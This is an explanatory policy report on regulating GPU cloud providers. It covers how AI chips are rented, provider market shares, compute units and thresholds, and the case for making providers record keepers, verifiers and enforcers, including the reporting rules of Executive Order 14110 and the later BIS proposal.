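# Regulating GPU cloud providers: capacity reporting, allocation rules and environmental disclosure

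## How computing power is rented, and from whom

A GPU cloud is a service that rents out access to artificial intelligence (AI) chips in a data centre over a network. Graphics processing units (GPUs) were first designed to draw images, but they also suit the arithmetic of AI models. "GPU" here includes other AI accelerators, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Customers use the rented computing power, or "compute", to train and run AI models. Most organisations that use advanced AI chips rent them, including large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments and researchers have therefore proposed placing legal duties on the companies that run the chips, and some of those duties are already law. How well these duties work depends on who owns the chips, who can observe their use and what the rental contracts promise.

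### One chip, from designer to user

The American company Nvidia designs AI chips such as the H100, released in 2022, and pays a contract manufacturer to make them. It keeps the design but owns each chip only until it sells it, and it may not know where the chip ends up. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who holds the world's AI chips, notes that vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a server assembler. Nvidia does know its biggest buyers, though its other sales are harder to trace. According to its disclosures, which Epoch AI uses in its estimates, four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

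The server maker typically mounts eight H100s in one machine with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. It owns the hardware briefly and knows the delivery address. The machine then goes into a data centre that may belong to another company. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, lowered its revenue forecast for the year in November 2025 because an outside data-centre developer was behind schedule. The landlord owns the building, the power connection and often the cooling. It can control who enters and meter electricity to tell how hard the machines are working, but it learns almost nothing from the meter about whose work they are running.

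The next company is the compute provider, which runs the chips and rents out access to them. It usually owns them too, although outside investors may hold a share through a joint venture, or lenders may hold the chips as collateral. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) define the category more broadly. They include companies that keep most of their chips for internal use, such as Meta, so that a developer cannot escape a rule by saying it is not a customer, but they exclude services that offer only ready-made models.

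A cloud provider can observe more about how its chips are used than anyone upstream of it in the supply chain. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) lists what a data-centre operator can observe without looking inside a customer's work: how many chips the customer uses, of which types, at what times, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster (the group of linked machines). Running a finished model for users (inference) needs constant traffic with them, whereas a training run typically reads data stored on site. In the longer study, Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference and estimate how many operations each used. Providers could not check which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code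 and data. These conclusions are an assessment of what existing tools should allow, and the same study lists as an unsolved problem that customers may evade detection by disguising their workloads.

A reseller may stand between the provider and the user. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes a group of startups that lease capacity from cloud companies and resell it without owning any chips. Large companies also resell capacity. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft acquires some of its capacity from smaller clouds and rents it to its own customers. The provider knows the reseller it bills, but the names of the people using the H100 are in the reseller's records. A "know your customer" duty that covers only the provider's direct customers would therefore miss these users.

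The customer at the end of the chain owns the model, code and data, and is the only party that knows for certain what the chip is computing. It often sells access to the finished model to its own users, who never deal with a compute provider.

### Who the providers are

The largest providers are the hyperscalers, the biggest general cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Not all of this compute is for rent. As of early 2026, Meta had no cloud division and was renting from Google and CoreWeave. The other four divide their chips between paying customers, their own AI laboratories and their own products, such as search and advertising, and Epoch AI could not establish which use takes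 the most. A regulator therefore cannot work out from ownership figures how many chips are available to rent.

Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, it has 43 data centres with more than 850 megawatts of active power, and its customers include nine of the ten leading model providers. Other neoclouds include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and there are at least dozens more. Some neoclouds overlap with what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States support for national reasons. Sales to these projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies rather than states appear to own most of the projects.

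Resellers differ from neoclouds in owning no chips, but that difference is shrinking. The Information describes reseller startups that are finding capacity harder to obtain, some of which have begun to buy their own chips.

AI developers that own their clusters used to be the simplest case, because they didn't rent computing power. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used. SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026 and now rents part of its capacity to outsiders, including Anthropic and Google (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Google is even harder to classify. It designs TPUs, and Epoch AI estimates that these gave it more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. It rents TPUs out and uses them in its own laboratory. It also now sells complete TPU systems, which the head of its cloud unit credited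 with a meaningful part of the unit's growth (Haranas, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, 2026). A rule written for one type of company will therefore fit Google badly, so regulators have a better chance with a rule that covers an activity, such as renting chips to an outside party.

### Renting by the hour and renting for years

A customer can rent on demand, paying by the hour for whatever chips are free and returning them at any time. It can also reserve capacity by contracting for a set amount of computing power over a fixed term, which it usually pays for whether it uses the chips or not.

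CoreWeave, whose filings give an unusually clear view of the business, relies mainly on long contracts. Its average contract length rose from four years to five during 2025. Its backlog, the revenue it has yet to earn under signed contracts, grew from $15 billion to $66.8 billion over the same year. The backlog had reached $104 billion by August 2026, when the chief executive described the company's capacity as "sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). By the third quarter it was $132.5 billion.

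Customers often sign these contracts before the provider has the chips. CoreWeave ties its spending to demand already under contract, and some customers pay in advance. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company took in $2.1 billion of such advances in the third quarter of 2026, more than its operations generated in cash, and that it expected $9 billion in prepayments. A customer that pays in advance is close to being a lender, with a claim on machines that may not exist yet. That claim remains if delivery is late. When the data-centre developer fell behind schedule in 2025, the affected customer accepted later delivery and expiry dates, and CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract.

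Someone renting by the hour has no claim on next month's chips and no protection if the price rises. If a provider has sold its capacity years ahead, hourly customers compete for what reserved customers leave. In a slump, hourly customers have the advantage because they can leave, while reserved customers must keep paying. CoreWeave may be an extreme case. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for data centres out of operating cash and need their customers' money less, so the hyperscalers among them may be freer to keep chips available for short rentals. But where long contracts cover most of the stock, a rule about who gets chips first must either override contracts with customers who have already helped finance the capacity or apply only to the small remainder.

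### Three units of measurement

Rules on compute need a unit, and legislators have used three.

The first is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A total in FLOP measures the work that went into something, usually training a model, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures how fast a chip can work. Two well-known thresholds are totals. The EU's AI Act places additional requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶.

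Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure that US export controls apply to a chip. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits that represent each number). AI chips can often work twice as fast on numbers half as long, so without this multiplication a seller could make a chip look faster or slower by choosing which speed to quote.

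The third unit is the megawatt of IT power, the power the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overhead. Energy rules use it because grid operators and building owners already measure electricity.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s shows how the units relate. Nvidia rates the H100's SXM version, the one in most large clusters, at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. These "dense" figures exclude the speedup from a shortcut that skips zeros. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and Nvidia's own eight-chip server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts.

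| Measure | One H100 | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Peak speed, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| TPP | about 15,800 | about 158 million |
| Maximum power, chips alone | 0.7 kW | 7 MW |
| Maximum IT power, complete servers | about 1.3 kW | about 13 MW |

The TPP is the same at either speed (989 × 16 or 1,979 × 8). The power figure depends heavily on what is counted. The chips account for little more than half of what the servers can draw, and the server figure still omits separate storage and network switches. Epoch AI estimates, as a rule of thumb, that a whole AI data centre, including cooling, draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which would be 14 megawatts here. That is compatible with the table, since servers seldom run at maximum power.

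A training run's total computation depends on the cluster's speed, how long it runs and how efficiently it uses the chips. If the run keeps the chips at 40% of their 16-bit peak, the cluster performs about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, it passes the EU's threshold in 29 days and the American one in around 290. A developer working in 8-bit numbers at the same efficiency would need half as long. Calculating the total therefore requires records of how the chips were used, as well as an inventory of them.

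The ratios between the units also change as chips improve. Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3, so 10,000 of them equal about 23,000 H100s. OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity as electrical power: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1.1 in 2025. The ratio is partly an assumption, because Epoch derives its chip estimates from power disclosures, but it is clearly falling, so a fixed threshold in megawatts allows more computing each year.

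Thresholds also vary widely in reach. The EU's energy-reporting rule for data centres, which Heim and colleagues mention as an early precedent, starts at 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. About 400 H100s in complete servers would reach that threshold.

### Market shares, and the duties at issue

The most recent market figures come from Synergy Research Group, an analyst firm, and cover the third quarter of 2026. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in those three months, 55% more than a year earlier. AWS received 26% of that spending, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, SpaceX 3% and CoreWeave 2%. Over the year, AWS's share fell by three percentage points and Google's rose by three.

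These are shares of all cloud infrastructure, most of which does not involve AI chips. Monitor's *Prihodki oblačnih storitev dosegli rekordnih 168 milijard dolarjev*, a Slovenian magazine's account of the same Synergy data, puts AI services at about a third of the revenue, or some $56 billion. CoreWeave's $3.66 billion for the quarter would be around 6.5% of that, if nearly all its sales count as AI. Anthropic also appears in the ranking, with 2%, but owns very little of the hardware it uses, so a high rank does not show that a company owns chips. No public figure isolates the rental of AI chips. Still, both the revenue shares and Epoch AI's ownership estimates suggest that a handful of companies hold well over half the market, followed by a long, fast-growing tail of smaller ones.

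Governments have imposed or are considering several duties on these companies. Providers may have to report how much computing power they hold and how customers use it. They may have to verify customers' identities and obtain a licence before giving certain foreign customers remote access to chips, which means using them over a network without possessing them. Other rules would set who is served first when chips are scarce, or require providers to treat customers equally, including those that compete with the provider's own AI business. Environmental rules call for providers to publish their energy use, water use and emissions.

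## Why cloud providers were proposed as the point of control

A government that wants to oversee the training of powerful AI models can place duties on the developers, the chipmakers or the cloud providers that rent out the chips. The case for choosing cloud providers dates mainly from early 2024. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that governments can control compute more easily than the data, algorithms or talent that also go into a model. A month later, *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and other co-authors, applied that argument to cloud providers.

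### The chokepoint argument

The argument starts from the enormous amount of computing needed to train the most capable models. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim and colleagues put the growth in compute used for leading systems at a factor of 350 million in 13 years, or a doubling roughly every six months. Researchers have also found that a model's performance on its training task, such as predicting the next word, improves predictably with more compute, a pattern known as scaling laws. Some specialised systems need far less compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, surpassed human ability with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. The argument therefore covers only "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and a small model with a dangerous speciality could escape any rule based on compute.

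Compute is also unusually easy to detect, count and withhold. A large training run needs thousands of chips, usually in one place, along with cooling, a power connection and permits. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Chips have known speeds, so a regulator can add up their computing capacity. A chip doing one customer's work cannot do another's, so whoever holds it can exclude others. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold because anyone can easily copy them. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

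However, a country could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory. Even an inspector who finds the building will not learn which models its chips are training unless someone with access to the data centre's internal records reports it.

The next premise is that few firms supply compute. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. A few large firms also dominated cloud computing, though less completely. These market shares date from 2020 to 2023, and Sastry and colleagues warn that concentration could change.

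This suggests that governments could use compute to oversee how companies develop AI, but not that they need to. With most products, governments restrict harmful uses and hold manufacturers liable. Sastry and colleagues argue that doing the same for AI would come too late for the most severe risks. Once a model exists, anyone with a copy can run it on relatively few chips, and a criminal group or hostile state that stole one would have little fear of legal penalties. A model could also cause harm inside the company that built it, before any release.

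If the premises hold, regulating a few suppliers reaches every developer that depends on them, including developers the government does not know about. A stage of the supply chain where this is possible is called a chokepoint.

### Why the provider rather than the chip maker or the developer

Chip making is more concentrated than cloud computing, which favors chip makers as the point of control, but their influence largely ends with the sale. A government can forbid Nvidia to sell to a particular buyer, but once the chips are delivered, Nvidia cannot easily tell how they are used or take them back.

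A cloud provider deals with a customer for as long as the customer uses its computers. During that time, it can ask the customer questions, change the terms or end access without affecting other customers. Heim and colleagues therefore present duties on providers as more precise and adaptable than export controls on chips.

The provider also has billing records of the hardware and hours each customer used. Heim and colleagues consider these records very difficult or impossible for customers to falsify, whereas customers can fake much of the personal information they supply. The records can also be used to calculate the most computation a customer could have spent on training. Someone who rents 10,000 H100s for three days cannot pass the EU's training threshold on that cluster, even at the chips' full rated 8-bit speed.

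The usual reason for regulating cloud providers rather than developers is that a regulator would have fewer firms to supervise. One provider serves many AI companies and can identify the few with large usage. This argument is persuasive if the alternative is to supervise everyone who trains a model, but less so at the frontier. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of US firms producing frontier systems at five to ten, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Compute providers outnumber these frontier developers when neoclouds are included. A regulator concerned only with well-known laboratories would therefore save little work by supervising cloud providers instead.

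A stronger reason is that providers keep their own records, which a regulator can use to check a developer's account. Heim and colleagues point out that governments often rely on what AI companies report about themselves, and that these companies have growing incentives to obscure the facts. A provider may also be the only company to notice a large training run by a developer that has reported nothing.

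### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues describe four roles that a law could give to providers, which they call securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

A securer protects customers' models from theft. The most valuable target is a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. A law could require every data centre capable of training a frontier model to meet a set standard of physical and network security, as US rules already do for data centres that handle health or defence data. Heim and colleagues consider good current practice sufficient against most opportunistic attackers but "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers, so a serious standard would cost providers money. The standard would also leave gaps, because customers control their own staff and access rules.

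As record keepers, cloud providers would store information and hand it over when the law requires. They might have to record each large customer's legal identity and the hardware and hours it used, and keep those records for a fixed number of years. If a model later caused serious harm, investigators could find out who had trained it, even if the developer's own records were poor. Providers already collect most of this information, so record keeping is probably the cheapest role to impose.

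A provider acting as a verifier checks what customers say. Suppose developers must notify the government before training a model above a certain size, and a customer with a very large cluster says it is training several smaller models. The provider would compare this claim with the customer's usage and refer any mismatch to the regulator. The value of the check depends on how accurately providers can meter different workloads.

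Cloud providers can act as enforcers by withholding compute. A provider might have to refuse a customer any cluster above a set size until the customer proves it has notified the government or obtained approval. Providers routinely suspend accounts, and they could also take milder steps, such as reducing a customer's capacity during an investigation. But they cannot identify one banned model among many workloads without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider ordered to stop a particular model might therefore have to suspend the whole account, which would also stop harmless work.

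Executive Order 14110, since revoked, called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to go further by extending record keeping to domestic customers with very large usage, then adding verification and enforcement.

### The comparison with banks

Proponents most often compare cloud providers to banks, which must keep records, verify who their customers are and act against illicit payments. Shortly before the executive order of October 2023, the technology blog Interconnected argued that clouds would be easier to supervise than banks. The United States had more than 4,000 banks, 36 of them with assets above $100 billion, while the blog could list the American clouds that mattered for AI in a single sentence. The large cloud providers also host banks' computer systems, so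 they have experience working under strict rules. Neoclouds have since made the list much longer, but it is still far shorter than a list of banks.

The comparison with banks works well for identity checks. A cloud company can screen its customers against a sanctions list much as a bank does, and it has the same problem with shell companies.

The comparison between cloud providers and banks fails for reports of suspicious activity. Money laundering is a crime, while training a large model is not in itself a crime. A bank can also see the payer, payee and amount of each transfer, but a cloud provider sees only how much a customer computes, not what the computation is for. The provider would have little basis for calling one training run more suspicious than another of the same size. In practice it could report size, which makes the reporting duty more like the automatic reports that banks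 file on certain transactions.

Criminals avoid reports of large transactions by breaking them into several small ones, a practice known as "structuring". A developer could similarly divide its work among several providers, and no single provider would see the total. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a standard form, so that a regulator can combine the figures. For some purposes, though, size is the wrong test. Interconnected notes that a regulator worried about a terrorist organisation or a blacklisted company would want to know about even a tiny workload.

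Banks also depend less on any one customer than cloud providers do. CoreWeave has taken billions of dollars in advance from customers for whom it is buying chips, and a provider has good reason not to report or cut off a customer that is financing it. A reporting duty would need a regulator willing to punish providers that fail to report. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a similar point about independent monitors at AI companies, arguing that bank supervision works because it is backed by serious government penalties. US law also bars a firm from taking federally insured deposits without a charter. Heim and colleagues suggest chartering or registration as a way to enforce security rules on compute providers, which would give a regulator a charter or registration to revoke.

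### Objections and replies

Some of the largest developers own their clusters or lease whole clusters that no one else uses. Heim and colleagues' definition of a provider includes companies that run chips for their own use, so it covers developers that own their clusters. But these developers, including Google, Meta and SpaceX, would be reporting on themselves. A regulator would need its own inspectors or auditors to check their reports, just as it would under a law aimed at developers. Exclusive leases are less of a problem because a separate company still keeps the billing records, though a close partner, as Microsoft is to OpenAI, may be reluctant to report on the developer.

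The five largest owners' share of compute has been growing, which suggests that the premise of few suppliers still holds despite the rise of the neoclouds. But market share is a poor guide to how many companies could host one large training run. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can pass the EU's threshold in a month and would fit in an average CoreWeave data centre, so a company much smaller than CoreWeave could host such a run.

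A legislator can respond by applying the duty to any company with enough hardware, whatever its market share. This works within one country, though the regulator must supervise more firms. It does not stop customers from moving their work abroad, and Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on several countries adopting it.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated, because better algorithms and chips reduce the computing and money needed to reach a given level of ability. A threshold that covers only the most advanced models one year may cover many ordinary ones a few years later. When Heim and colleagues wrote in March 2024, the EU's threshold covered three or four existing models and the American threshold covered none. Interconnected doubted that anyone could set a lasting threshold.

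Heim and colleagues recommend regular reviews of thresholds. They also distinguish a model's absolute ability from its ability relative to other models. Cheaper training lets more developers match earlier models, but as long as extra compute keeps producing better models, the best ones will come from the few organisations that can afford the most compute. This argument works well for dangers that first appear at the frontier, but less well for dangers that persist as the ability spreads. If a model that can help design a pathogen needs 10²⁶ operations to train now and a tenth of that later, regulators must either lower the threshold and supervise many more customers, or leave it unchanged and miss most of the dangerous models.

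The objection that providers would become a private police force concerns the legitimacy of the whole arrangement. A provider would collect evidence about its customers, judge whether they had broken the rules and perhaps cut off their service. The proposed safeguards would limit the provider's duties to its very large corporate users and keep detailed records with the provider unless an investigation required them. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* also proposes procedural protections, including public consultation on rules and opportunities for judicial review.

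These protections suit a provider that carries out a government order. They fit less well when providers write AI safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them on their own initiative, as Heim and colleagues also suggest. A customer cut off under a private contract may have no public body to appeal to. The provider may also have its own AI models that compete with the customer's, so enforcement could conflict with any duty to treat customers equally. A law could reduce these risks by letting providers report violations but having a regulator or court decide whether to cut off access, except in emergencies.

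Regulation might also entrench the largest clouds, which can best afford to comply. Interconnected noted that Microsoft and OpenAI were promoting customer checks for clouds and called this a classic case of regulation that benefits incumbents, although it still supported the checks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists OpenAI as an affiliation for five of its nineteen authors, including Sastry. This is a reason to look closely at who would bear the costs, though it does not make their argument wrong. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because the duties would apply only to providers with large AI clusters and to customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Neoclouds with such clusters would still have to follow the same rules as Microsoft, but with far smaller legal departments.

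### Regulating developers directly

The main alternative is to place the duties on the companies that build the models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found four such duties that recur in US state and international legislation. They include adopting a written safety framework, publishing it and assessing a model's risks.

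Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going much further in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. He opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

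The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a system in which developers would assess each frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, without waiting for a commercial release. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the government could block training runs as well as releases. Outside evaluators, modeled on bank examiners, would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.

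The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. A developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help create the next one. Parekh puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of 14 days.

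A cloud provider could do very little of this. It cannot assess a model it has no access to, or confirm that a developer ran a particular safety test. It also could not police the waiting period, since its records show how many chips are busy but not whether researchers are using the model running on them to help design its successor. Developer duties also cover clusters that developers own as well as those they rent, whereas the largest gap in the case for regulating providers is that it leaves out owned clusters.

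Amodei's preferred way of controlling the pace of development further reduces the role of cloud providers. In September he suggested either limiting the compute that companies spend on research into new capabilities or blocking models that reach certain levels of ability without adequate safeguards. He now prefers the second option, with a qualified agency testing the models, because it rewards companies for making models safer. Providers' records would have been an obvious way to check compliance with a compute limit, though they could hardly have separated capabilities research from other work. The essential evidence for a test of ability comes from examining the model.

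This approach requires an agency that can carry out the examinations. The Institute for Security and Technology found a weakness in another proposed framework, in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model anyway if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the centre's staff and tools. The institute suggested that, with only about five frontier laboratories, having the government assess models itself could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors.

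Amodei also has a stake in the rules. In September, Karpf argued that Amodei's moral concerns and commercial interests could not be aligned, and that society could not rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. The November outline partly addresses this concern by giving a government agency the power to stop a training run. It would also leave states free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and compliance alone would not protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both positions but considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate", which suggests that a law built on them could require too little.

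The greater difficulty with a law on developers is that the regulator must know who they are. According to Quartz (2026), a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The financial test would exempt small companies and keep the law from covering more of them as training becomes cheaper. But it would also exempt a little-known company that trained a powerful model on a modest budget, and a company trying to hide a large training run would not volunteer its accounts. A cloud provider can see that a customer has rented 10,000 chips for a month, even if it cannot see the customer's total research spending.

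Providers could also help enforce decisions about known developers. If an agency blocked a training run on rented chips, it could order the provider to cut off the developer's access. If the developer owned the chips, the agency would have to rely on the developer to comply, or get a court order and have someone enter the building to enforce it.

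## Reporting how much computing power exists and how it is used

A provider's records help a government only if someone has to hand them over, and a law can require two different reports. A capacity report states where the machines a company holds are located and how many operations per second they can perform, whether or not they are in use. A workload report describes one large job, usually the training of a model, and measures it in total operations. A company with an idle cluster therefore has capacity to report but no workload, while a developer that runs a large job entirely on rented chips has a workload to report but no capacity.

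The United States included both reporting duties in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order and the proposal that followed it show in detail what such duties involve and which parts are hard to draft.

### What the executive order required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports on large computing clusters and large AI models. It also told the Secretary to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report on certain foreign customers.

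| | Large clusters | Large models | Foreign customers' training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | The developer | The US cloud provider |
| What they report | Existence, location and total computing power | Training activities, protection of the model's weights, results of safety tests | The customer's identity and the existence of the run |
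| Threshold | 10²⁰ operations per second | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ per second |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | Defense Production Act | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |

A cluster counted only if its machines were in a single data centre and connected, directly or through one another, by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second. The 10²⁰ threshold applied to a cluster's theoretical maximum capacity, so a cluster counted in full even when idle. All these thresholds were interim, and Commerce could replace them.

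The duty on foreign customers reached through resellers. A US provider would have had to bar any foreign reseller that did not report its own foreign customers' large training runs, and then pass those reports to Commerce. (Customer identity checks, which the order also called for, are a separate duty.)

Providers did not have to report on American customers. If an American developer trained a large model on rented chips, the developer would report the training run and the provider would report the cluster, but nobody had to compare the two reports. Heim and colleagues noted that the order set out no method for verifying what developers reported.

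### From one survey to quarterly reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, sent a one-time mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. In September, BIS proposed making the reporting regular. Under the proposal, announced in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (BIS, 2024), the requirement would apply to "the world's leading" AI developers and cloud providers.

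Under the rule proposed in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations, obtaining a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, or planning to do either within six months. A company expecting to take over a large cluster in September would therefore have to give notice by 15 April. BIS would reply with detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing.

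BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies, all of them large, exceeded the thresholds at the time. It estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, about the work of two or three full-time employees. That is little time by the standards of industrial reporting, but the estimate doesn't include what a company might lose by disclosing its plans.

BIS also changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the required network speed to more than 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some slower clusters. It also dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so the definition would cover companies that link several buildings to work as one machine, which the order's wording had left out. Two smaller changes specified how companies should measure computing speed. They would have to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations,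 so they could not halve their figures by counting it as one. They would also have to report speeds without "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles Nvidia's figures.

The proposal covered models in much more detail than clusters. It listed four topics that BIS's questions had to cover, all concerning models: training activities, ownership and protection of the weights, safety testing, and other matters of safety or national security. BIS could have added questions about a cluster's location and speed, which the order had specifically required, but the rule did not oblige it to. The trigger for reporting was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of a cluster. Read literally, the rule would have produced a record of new clusters, but no ongoing information about how busy existing ones were or who was renting them.

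### The survey power behind the proposal

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act is better known for letting the government put its orders ahead of other customers', but it also lets the President demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Presidents have delegated this information-gathering power to the Commerce Department, which uses it to survey industries about their production, supply chains and finances.

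To use the power for AI, BIS had to connect AI models with defence. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already use AI, and that more capable models would improve these products. The government therefore needed, in its view, to know how many companies could build such models, how reliable the models were, how well their owners protected them from theft, and what the models might enable an enemy to do.

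The argument that the government needs this information to plan the defence industry fits capacity reports best. Counting the country's large clusters is much like counting its shipyards, which is what an industrial survey is for. The argument is weaker for a developer's test results on biological weapons, although BIS made a reasonable case that these results bear on threats the industry must prepare for. Under a law whose stated purpose was public safety, the government would not need to justify collecting them as defence planning.

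Heim and colleagues also doubted that the Act could support a permanent scheme. They thought it allowed the government to require information for industrial assessments but did not go as far as establishing continuous reporting and verification. BIS proposed repeated surveys as a way to get continuous reporting. For verification, the Act mentions inspections and sworn testimony, but the procedure BIS proposed consisted of written questions and answers. That procedure itself would have done little to catch a company that gave complete but false answers.

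### What became of the proposal

Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, about three months before the order was revoked. The department's spring 2025 list of planned regulations, reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), still placed the reporting rule at the "final rule" stage, but the list creates no duties. AGORA, a database of AI policies, marks the rule as not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and BIS does not appear to have issued a final version since.

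As of December 2026, there appears to be no general US federal duty to report AI computing capacity. The closest equivalent is an interim rule of 19 November 2026, which, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, has reporting requirements for companies that want an exclusion from certain licensing requirements. In the European Union, data centres above 500 kilowatts report their installed IT power, but under energy law.

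Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect reports but left the Defense Production Act in force, and BIS has continued to use other reporting powers in that Act. A later administration could probably conduct another survey like the January 2024 one without a new law, although a standing duty on cloud providers to report their customers' work would be more legally secure if Congress enacted it.

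### The thresholds in chips and days

Neither the order nor the proposal specified the numerical precision for the cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. At the H100's rated 16-bit speed, about 101,000 chips reach the threshold, while at its 8-bit speed 51,000 are enough. The order's wording did not rule out also counting the speedup from sparsity, which would lower the 8-bit figure to about 25,000.

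The table shows how long three clusters would need to perform 10²⁶ operations if they kept their chips at 40% of peak speed.

| H100s | Peak speed, 16-bit | Peak speed, 8-bit | Days to 10²⁶ in 16-bit | Days to 10²⁶ in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ per second | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ per second | 293 | 146 |
| 51,000 | 5.0 × 10¹⁹ per second | 1.0 × 10²⁰ per second | 57 | 29 |
| 101,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ per second | 2.0 × 10²⁰ per second | 29 | 14 |

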